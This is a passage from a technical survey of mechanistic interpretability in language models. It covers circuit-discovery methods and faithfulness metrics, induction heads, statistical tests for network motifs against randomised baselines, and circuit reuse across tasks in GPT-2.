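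Backups are a serious problem for any method that scores units one at a time. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, even though the intact model relies on the name movers. When the researchers held some of the later units at their normal values so that those units couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But holding *all* later heads fixed while searching for circuits made the circuits worse in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B.

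### Measuring faithfulness

After scoring the units or edges, the analyst keeps the highest-ranked ones as the circuit *C*, ablates everything else, and checks how much of the behaviour is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

Here *m*(full) is the metric for the intact model, and *m*(empty) is the metric with every unit ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the proposed circuit 3.3. Then

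faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the ablated model and the full one. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure that doesn't subtract the ablated model's score. Their circuit's score came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87%. In the invented example, the simpler measure would give 3.3 / 4.0, or 82.5%, instead of 80%, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

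Faithfulness can be greater than 1 because some units reduce the logit difference. If the analyst leaves out the negative name movers, nothing offsets the name movers, and the circuit might reach a logit difference of 4.7. Its faithfulness would then be 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. Such a circuit describes the model less accurately because it outperforms the model on the task.

A circuit can also score close to 1 while omitting heads that affect the answer. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, making it more faithful than their complete circuit. To catch such omissions, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared how each then performed. If the circuit is complete, the two should decline together.

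The simple circuit failed this test even for randomly chosen heads. The full circuit passed for random heads and for whole classes, but a search for the most damaging combinations found some that opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even this unusually thorough analysis missed some of the model's backup mechanisms.

### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts at the output and works towards the input. At each unit, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the algorithm restores it. The edges that remain form the circuit.

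Conmy and colleagues measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens and therefore works for any task. One of their tests was the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it visited the edges. It also has to run the model again for every edge.

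Attribution patching avoids these repeated runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. The gradient shows how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. If it stayed constant all the way from the clean activation *z* to the corrupted activation *z′*, the effect of the whole patch would be the difference in activation times the gradient. For an edge from *u* to *v*,

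estimated change in *m* = (*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∂*m*/∂(input of *v*)

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. A single backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) provides the gradients for all edges at once. The total cost is two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, where exact patching of GPT-2 Small needs more than 32,000 forward passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this cheap estimate, applied to edges, also recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC and the other methods of the time.

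The estimate fails when the metric doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching in the corrupted activation would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and uses the average:

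estimated change in *m* = (*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · (1/*n*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

Here *gₖ* is the gradient of *m* with respect to the input of *v* when the model runs on a blend of the prompts, *e′* + (*k*/*n*)(*e* − *e′*), where *e* and *e′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The blend uses embeddings because words cannot be averaged. Suppose that the activation in the example above moves in proportion to the blend. With *n* = 5 it takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, close to the true value of −1.

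Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were usually enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as attribution patching. They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits found by attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

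EAP-IG was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which make up most of a small circuit, but its total error was not consistently lower. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimated one head in the indirect-object circuit by a factor of 4.4. A correction for curvature raised the overlap with the true top five heads on the Greater-Than task from 70% to 83%. When an account depends on a few particular units, it makes sense to patch those units exactly, which takes little compute for so few.

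### Which methods do best

MIB compares methods on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which Mueller and colleagues summarise in two ways. CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that perform well. CMD (the integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. A CMD of 0 is perfect. Some of Mueller and colleagues' CMD results were:

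| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

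EAP-IG did best on average. Circuits built from whole units did badly, partly because including a unit counts as including all of its outgoing edges. Exact patching's poor result on Qwen is more surprising, since the gradient methods only approximate it. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also scores each edge separately, but the backup heads show that the effect of removing many parts together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

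Later methods improved on these scores. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find their neuron circuits, changes how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of the network, and also worked well for edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), resampled the prompts many times and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative. This method matched or beat EAP-IG on most tasks, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14.

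Other methods learn the ranking by training. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAttr, which gives each unit or edge an adjustable score. At every training step, MAttr picks a circuit size at random, partly ablates the units or edges ranked too low to fit within that size, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. It ranked first on the MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

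These are CPR scores. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score exactly 1, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. MAttr is very good at finding parts that promote an answer, but this score isn't evidence that it finds the mechanism as it operates in the full model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They propose an additional measure that gives small circuits more weight.

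Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. They summed 1 − CMD across the combinations, and JuntaLearner's circuits scored 9.1 out of a possible 12. MAttr's scored 1.0, although they recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. JuntaLearner searches for sets of units that do the most damage when corrupted together, so it was better at finding circuits whose removal stops the behaviour, while MAttr, which ablates everything outside the circuit during training, often did better on faithfulness. In a separate comparison limited to attention heads, JuntaLearner with standard settings was hardly better than exact patching of single heads. It took about 15 minutes on Llama, compared with 97 for patching, but was slower than patching on the two smaller models.

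EAP-IG on edges is still a sensible first search because it needs little compute or tuning. The learned methods are worth the extra effort when units are likely to compensate for one another.

### How much the score depends on the test

All of these scores also depend on how the analyst ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

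- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate units, edges or whole paths;
- whether to replace activations with zero, an average, noise or values from another prompt;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at particular ones;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They reviewed seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

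Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%, changing the ablation method but not the circuit. Scores were much higher when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every token. Ablating edges at particular tokens, which best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that with a different test, Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less and included different edges.

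The order of averaging also affects the score. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both, averaging first gives (2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got considerably higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. They also found large differences between individual prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it on few of them.

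Some of this variation arises because different ablations measure different things, not because of measurement error. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about each token's position. Setting it to zero breaks the program, so the edge seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. The edge belongs to the circuit if the task includes working out positions, but not if the task takes them as given. Three automatic methods, including ACDC, had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct circuit for the type of ablation they used.

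Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which the researcher describes it. A circuit made of edges needs edge ablations, and one that specifies tokens needs ablations at those tokens. If no ablation is clearly the correct choice, the researcher can run the test twice, replacing activations first with averages and then with values from other prompts. The researcher can make a broad claim if the score stays about the same, but should name the ablation in the claim if the score changes a lot. Reporting the spread across prompts along with the average shows whether high and low scores are cancelling out.

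It also helps to test random circuits of the same size, which show how much of a score comes from size alone, and to use prompts that weren't part of the search. MIB's private test set, for instance, contains names that don't appear in the public data. Different search methods can disagree about which units matter, so it is worth checking the result with a second method. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts several methods in one software library, so a researcher can run them on the same task and compare the circuits.

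## Deciding that a pattern recurs

A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness and still be the only one of its kind. Before searching for its wiring elsewhere in the network, a researcher should settle what would count as finding it again. A strict definition of a motif would have four requirements:

1. The units fill the same roles, such as marking brackets or quotation marks that are already closed.
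2. The connections between the roles match, including whether they excite or inhibit. A connection that changes where a head attends is also different from one that changes what the head copies.
3. Matching interventions have matching effects. Ablating the unit that does the marking should cause the same kind of mistake in both circuits.
4. The pattern occurs more often than chance would produce in a network with the same layers and the same number of connections.

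Researchers have at least partly checked the first three for the best-known motifs. The fourth is standard in systems biology, but interpretability researchers have rarely tried to meet it.

### Rotated curves and merged dog heads

InceptionV1's curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The network is convolutional, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each nearby place in the image where the earlier neuron might fire. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one detects a suitable piece of curve at each point along it. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative at those points.

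The grids also rotate with the detectors. If *W*(α, β) is the grid from an early detector at angle α to a later one at angle β, then approximately

*W*(α + θ, β + θ) = *W*(α, β) rotated by θ

In an equivariant circuit, the detectors for different orientations are rotated versions of one another. Someone who understands one detector can therefore predict the weights of all the others and check the prediction against the actual weights. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their description of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original.

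"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses the name "unioning over cases" for the pattern in the dog-head circuit, where the left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other and then merge. The network keeps track of how the eyes, fur and snout are arranged, though it could have ignored direction and responded to any jumble of them. For example, its detectors for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. The merging neuron's excitatory weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two cases, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. Some more direct paths bypass both pathways.

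How surprising this pattern is depends on how strictly we define it. In the loosest version, two units excite a third. If every weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of all pairs of inputs would do this. In the stricter version, which has five units and six connections, each of the two pathways excites its own next unit, inhibits the other pathway's next unit, and excites the merging neuron. All six signs would be right by chance in only one case in 64. This makes the strict version much better evidence of a shared mechanism, although a large network contains so many sets of five neurons that chance could still produce many matches.

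Olah and colleagues do not count how often such patterns occur. Their third example of a motif, superposition, relied on the car circuit that Cammarata has since reinterpreted. Identifying a motif depends on labeling its units correctly, so doubts about the labels also cast doubt on the motif.

### How an induction head works

The best-understood motif in transformers consists of two attention heads in different layers. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, the two heads together make the model more likely to predict B. This helps with a name like "Dursley", which a model has to produce as several tokens. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs.

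They describe each head with two matrices. The QK matrix, which combines the head's query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, which combines its value and output matrices, determines what it copies. Leaving out some scaling, for a head at position *i* and an earlier position *j*,

score(*i*, *j*) = *xᵢ*ᵀ QK *xⱼ*

output at *i* = sum over *j* of *aᵢⱼ* OV *xⱼ*

Here *xᵢ*, the residual stream at position *i*, supplies the query, and *xⱼ* supplies the key. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights *aᵢⱼ* by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights add up to 1.

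A single layer can't do this, because in the first layer the stream at each position contains only that position's token and perhaps its place in the text. A head at the second A can compare A with B, but the stream at B contains no information that B came right after an A. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information at B's position.

Suppose the text is "A B … A", where tokens A and B have vectors *a* and *b*. The matrices are numbered by layer.

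1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At B, it adds OV₁*a* to the stream, which becomes *b* + OV₁*a*. The stream there now contains the token B and a record that the token before it was A.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second A computes a score for each earlier position. Its query comes mainly from *a*, so the score for B's position is *a*ᵀ QK₂ (*b* + OV₁*a*) = *a*ᵀ QK₂ *b* + *a*ᵀ QK₂ OV₁ *a*.
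3. If the matrix QK₂OV₁ matches each token with itself, the last term is large. At a position that follows some other token C, the corresponding term is *a*ᵀ QK₂ OV₁ *c*, which is small. The softmax therefore concentrates the head's attention on B.
4. The head adds OV₂(*b* + OV₁*a*) to the stream at the second A. If *U* is the matrix that converts the stream into logits, and *U* OV₂ also matches each token with itself, then the term *U* OV₂ *b* raises the logit of B.

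Suppose, for example, that the score is 8 for B's position and 0 for nine others. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, B receives 2,981 / 2,990, or 99.7%, of the attention. If the head adds 5 to a token's logit when it attends only to that token, it adds 4.98 to B's, which makes B about 146 times as likely as before relative to a token whose logit hasn't changed.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output becomes part of the second head's key. In Q-composition, that output becomes part of the query. Both change where the second head attends. In V-composition, the first head's output becomes part of the value, which changes what information the second head moves.

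None of the steps depends on what A and B are. *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features* (Olah, 2025) restates them for features in general. The previous-token head turns a feature X into a different feature, prev(X), meaning "the previous token was X". The induction head then matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and turns whatever feature is at the matched position into one that makes the model produce that feature. If the features are broader than single tokens, the same circuit could also continue patterns that repeat only approximately.

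### Checking the weights

The derivation requires two matrices to match tokens with themselves, QK₂OV₁ for attention and OV₂ for copying. Written out for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each would have 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the OV matrix, written out in this way, means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a convenient summary is

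(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. The induction heads in the two-layer model were at the positive extreme for both matrices.

This is not circular, even though the researchers first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. Strong composition only means that the combined matrix is large, and a large matrix can have eigenvalues of either sign. A better objection, which Elhage and colleagues raise themselves, is that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues copies on average but can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

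They measured the strength of K-composition by the size of the combined matrix relative to its parts,

‖QK₂OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ × ‖OV₁‖)

and subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shape. In their original diagram, the induction heads seemed to depend on a single previous-token head. They later found a bug that had hidden most other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism survived, but the wiring was less uniform than it had looked.

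Other wiring could produce the same behaviour. At the second A, an early head could attend to the first A and copy its *position*. A later head could then use that position in its query and attend one place further along. This would be Q-composition, but the output alone would not reveal the difference. It requires heads to be able to copy position information from one token to another. *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that some models use positions only to calculate attention, so this mechanism is unavailable to them unless they recompute the positions internally.

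### Scoring heads in larger models

Analysing weights this way is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They used random tokens because, on ordinary text, a head could pass by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next.

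If the sequence has *L* random tokens and then repeats, the score for prefix matching is

prefix-matching score = average of *a*(*i*, *i* − *L* + 1)

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and *i* runs over the repeated part. With 25 tokens, position 30 repeats position 5, so an induction head should attend to position 6. A perfect head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives position 6 only about 3%.

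*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) measures copying with a score based on the eigenvalues, which is also 1 for an ideal induction head. Other scores measure how much the head adds to the correct token's logit on the repeated sequence. Copying alone isn't enough to identify an induction head. Wang and colleagues found that most name movers and backup name movers in GPT-2 Small also raise the next token's logit on repeated random sequences, but the two induction heads in their circuit were both among the top five of the model's 144 heads for prefix matching.

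The cutoff matters as well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) classifies a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both scores, and seven of the 1,024 heads qualify. About 51 heads are above the 95th percentile on each score, so two or three would be above it on both if the scores were unrelated. Seven is more than that, but not overwhelmingly more. A percentile cutoff could also pick out a few "induction heads" in a network with random weights, which a fixed minimum score would avoid.

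The scores also depend on what kind of copying they test for. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a concept, such as a word made of several tokens. The concept heads tend to attend to the *last* token of the word to be copied, so the ordinary prefix-matching score can miss them. A few heads in each model rank highly for both kinds of copying. The two kinds can count as separate motifs or as versions of one, depending on how abstractly we describe the heads' roles.

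*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tests the effect of intervention by comparing ablation of the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to ablation of the same number of random heads. Removing the high-scoring heads did much more damage to the models' ability to pick up patterns from examples in the prompt. A more specific test left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This removes that attention step without removing everything else the heads do. The result is good evidence that the step matters for these tasks, but the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning generally needs much more evidence.

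### Successor heads and copy suppression

Successor heads act much like copying heads, but they promote the next item in a sequence instead of the item they attend to. When such a head attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday". The same head also handles months and numbers, which suggests a common mechanism rather than a separate table for each sequence. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found these heads in language models of different sizes and architectures, and found that a shared set of "mod 10" features, which group numbers by their last digit, underlies the increments. However, the heads are polysemantic, so "successor head" describes only part of what they do.

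In copy suppression, a head attends to a previous token that earlier layers already predict, and lowers that token's logit. The output of those layers determines where the head attends, so this is a case of Q-composition. The negative name movers in GPT-2 Small do this. Wang and colleagues found that they also lower the next token's logit on repeated random tokens, so their effect isn't limited to names. An analyst who ignored the sign of a head's effect would class these heads with ordinary name movers, since both attend to a name and strongly affect its logit.

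Both cases describe single heads, and the evidence is mostly about the same kind of head appearing in different places. This supports universality more directly than it supports a motif, which also requires recurring connections between heads.

### Counting patterns against randomised networks

Systems biologists define a motif statistically. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, counted every pattern of three or four connected nodes in networks of genes, neurons, species, logic gates and web pages. There are 13 possible patterns for three nodes with directed connections, and 199 for four. They then counted the same patterns in randomised versions of each network and calculated

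*z* = (observed count − mean count in randomised networks) / standard deviation in randomised networks

A pattern counted as a motif if fewer than 1% of the randomised networks contained it at least as often as the real network did. It also had to occur at least four times in the real network, with entirely different nodes each time.

Every node in the randomised networks kept its original number of incoming and outgoing connections. Otherwise, a few highly connected nodes could make many patterns look significant. One way to preserve these numbers is to pick two connections, *u* → *v* and *x* → *y*, swap their endpoints to get *u* → *y* and *x* → *v*, and repeat many times. For four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues also preserved the counts of all three-node patterns, so that a larger pattern wouldn't qualify merely because it contained a smaller motif. According to *Subgraph covers* (2014),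 most later studies skipped this step.

In a small invented example, a network has three layers of five units. Each unit in layer 1 sends one connection to layer 2 and one directly to layer 3, and each unit in layer 2 sends one connection to layer 3. Every unit in layer 2 receives one connection, and every unit in layer 3 receives one from each earlier layer. In a feed-forward loop, X connects to Y, Y connects to Z, and X connects directly to Z. To count these loops, we count the layer-1 units whose direct and two-step routes end at the same unit.

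Suppose we observe three loops. To get the randomised networks, we shuffle the endpoints within each pair of layers, so that every unit keeps its number of connections to each layer. A unit's two routes then meet with a probability of 1/5, so the mean count is 5 × 1/5 = 1. The standard deviation also happens to be 1, which gives

*z* = (3 − 1) / 1 = 2

The endpoints of the two routes can be paired in 120 ways, and 11 of them give three or more loops, so the probability of a value at least this high is 9%, compared with about 2% in a normal distribution. With all five loops, *z* would be 4 and the probability 1/120, or 0.8%. For small circuits, reporting the share of randomised networks with at least the observed count is therefore safer than relying on *z*.

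Some of Milo and colleagues' results for three-node patterns were:

| Network | Pattern | Observed | Randomised (mean ± SD) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Neurons in a nematode worm | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic logic chip (s15850) | Feed-forward loop | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| Food web, St. Martin Island | Chain of three | 469 | 450 ± 10 | not significant |

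The food web contains more than ten times as many chains as the bacterium has feed-forward loops, but randomised versions of the food web contain nearly as many chains as the real one. A motif can be rare, as long as it is more common in the real network than in the randomised ones.

Testing 199 patterns at a cutoff of 1% should produce about two false positives. The results for different patterns also aren't independent. *Network motifs come in sets* (Ginoza, 2009) found that swapping connections changes the counts of different patterns together. The choice of randomised network can also reverse a result. When *Random Graphs with Prescribed K-Core Sequences* (2021) replaced the usual randomisation with one that preserves how deeply each node sits in the densely connected part of the network, many patterns in two datasets switched between over-represented and under-represented.

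A significant count also doesn't establish what a pattern is for. IEEE's *Network motifs* notes that a motif can result from how a network grew, without any selection for its function. Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss patterns that are functionally important but not significantly more frequent than in the randomised networks. An induction circuit could be essential to a model even if its wiring were no more common than chance would produce. Researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out.

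### A fair comparison for transformer circuits

Nobody seems to have published such a count for a language model's circuits. The nearest work is on small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) counts all the three-node patterns in these networks and uses the counts, along with other structural features, to predict how well the networks perform.

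GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which make 620,620 sets of three, so counting the patterns among them is easy. But the residual stream connects every unit to all the units in later layers, so in the complete graph any three units from different layers form a feed-forward loop. A count is therefore informative only in a circuit from which the analyst has removed the weak connections, and it depends on the threshold for removing them. A result that holds across a range of thresholds would be more convincing.

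The randomised networks would have to follow the transformer's layer order. Information in a transformer can't flow back to an earlier layer during a single pass, so only four of the 13 three-node patterns are possible: the chain, the feed-forward loop, one unit connecting to two others, and two units connecting to a third. If the randomised networks contained backward connections, some of their connections would form patterns that a transformer can't contain, and the four possible patterns could look unusually frequent in the real circuit.

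The types of units and connections also matter when testing whether a pattern recurs. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research programmes, analyses networks that link people, funders and research outputs. Its randomisation preserves each node's type and its number of incoming and outgoing connections of each type. The same method could be applied to a transformer by treating heads and MLP blocks as different types of unit, and connections into a head's query, key and value as different types of connection. An analyst could then test whether previous-token heads connect to the keys of copying heads more often than in the randomised networks. The analyst would have to identify both kinds of head without using the connections between them, or the result would be circular.

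This approach can't test every motif. *People, Places & Things* points out that some counts are the same in every randomised network because they depend only on what the randomisation preserves. For instance, the number of ways two inputs can converge on one unit depends only on how many inputs each unit has. The loose version of union over cases would therefore always get a *z* of about zero, however important it was. The approach could still test the strict version, which has inhibition between the pathways, if the randomisation allowed those inhibitory connections to change.

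A circuit search keeps only units that lie on a path from the input to the output. Swapping connections afterwards can leave some units on no such path, which makes the randomised circuits unlike anything the search would return. An alternative is to randomise the model before the search, rather than the circuit afterwards.

### Random weights as a control

Meloux and colleagues recommend this kind of control for interpretability in general. They give examples of several methods besides sparse autoencoders that produce plausible explanations for random networks. Some maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier still look sensible after someone randomises its weights. Studies have reported similar problems for probes, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, a way of matching an algorithm to a network by intervening on both.

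The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the model and compare the results. Let *T* be whatever the analysis measures, such as the accuracy of a probe, the faithfulness of a circuit or the number of times a pattern occurs. With *B* randomised models,

*p* = (1 + number of randomised models with *T* at least as high as the real model's) / (*B* + 1)

If three out of 100 randomised models do as well as the real one, *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised models the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so 20 can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

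Meloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks. In the first, they trained linear probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. A random network still preserves a lot of information about which words are in the text, which a probe can learn to use. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

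The third task had a more positive result. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This time the researchers kept the token vectors and randomised only the later layers, which reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that. The model therefore computes something about location, but much of what a probe finds is already in the token vectors.

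The choice of weights to randomise determines which alternative explanation the test rules out. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters. Randomising everything except the token vectors tests whether the later layers add anything, and randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. Partly trained versions of the model can show whether a pattern appears only once the model has learned the behaviour. Meloux and colleagues call the comparison with random weights "a low bar", since a finding can pass it and still be one of several explanations that fit equally well. They also exempt exploratory work, which fairly describes the early search for motifs in vision models.

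For motifs, the control would mean repeating the whole procedure on each randomised model, including the circuit search, the threshold and the labelling of roles. Random networks are unlikely to contain real induction heads, because prefix matching needs two heads in different layers to work together. Simpler patterns, such as several units feeding into one, could easily appear as often in random networks as in the trained model. They would then reflect the architecture or the search method, and finding them in many circuits would be no evidence of what the model had learned.

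## Testing whether tasks share a circuit, and whether one task has only one

Induction heads are a small pattern. Accounts of reasoning would be much easier to build if larger circuits recurred too, because understanding one task would help to explain the next. In the worst case, a model uses a different circuit for every task, and the full set of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Several studies have found pairs of tasks that share much of their circuits. But two studies from 2026 found that many shared units matter for nearly every task, and that the circuit for a single task can combine several mechanisms.

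### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification with Colored Objects. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and end with a question about the pencil's colour. One solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Small does badly at Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it also has the circuit for indirect object identification.

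They found that the model handles both tasks in three stages:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word has occurred before. This is a name in one task and the object in question in the other.
2. Heads in the middle layers bring this information to the last position.
3. Mover heads copy one of the candidates, a name or a colour, to the output.

The main difference is in the middle stage, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the names task, while "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right object in the colours task. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the level of choosing randomly among three colours. Doing the same to random heads changed almost nothing.

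Of the 32 heads among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover were used only for names, and three content gatherers were used only for colours.

Not all tasks overlap this much. The Greater-Than circuit in the same model has 18 parts, and shares three with the circuit for names and four with the circuit for colours. A circuit for naming capital cities has 16 parts, and shares four with both. All four are mover heads, which makes sense because this task also ends by moving an answer to the last position. These overlaps are 17–25% when divided by the size of one circuit, and would be even lower if calculated in the same way as the 78%.

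The best evidence of a common mechanism comes from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question, so its mistakes came from choosing the wrong one. Its inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

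This intervention requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a method for making the model more accurate. Part of the gain is unsurprising. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers should help on any task, and doing this alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Intervening only on the inhibition heads is more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names predicts. This is much better evidence than a count of shared heads, because it tests the effect of inhibition heads on mover heads in a task that the original researchers never studied.

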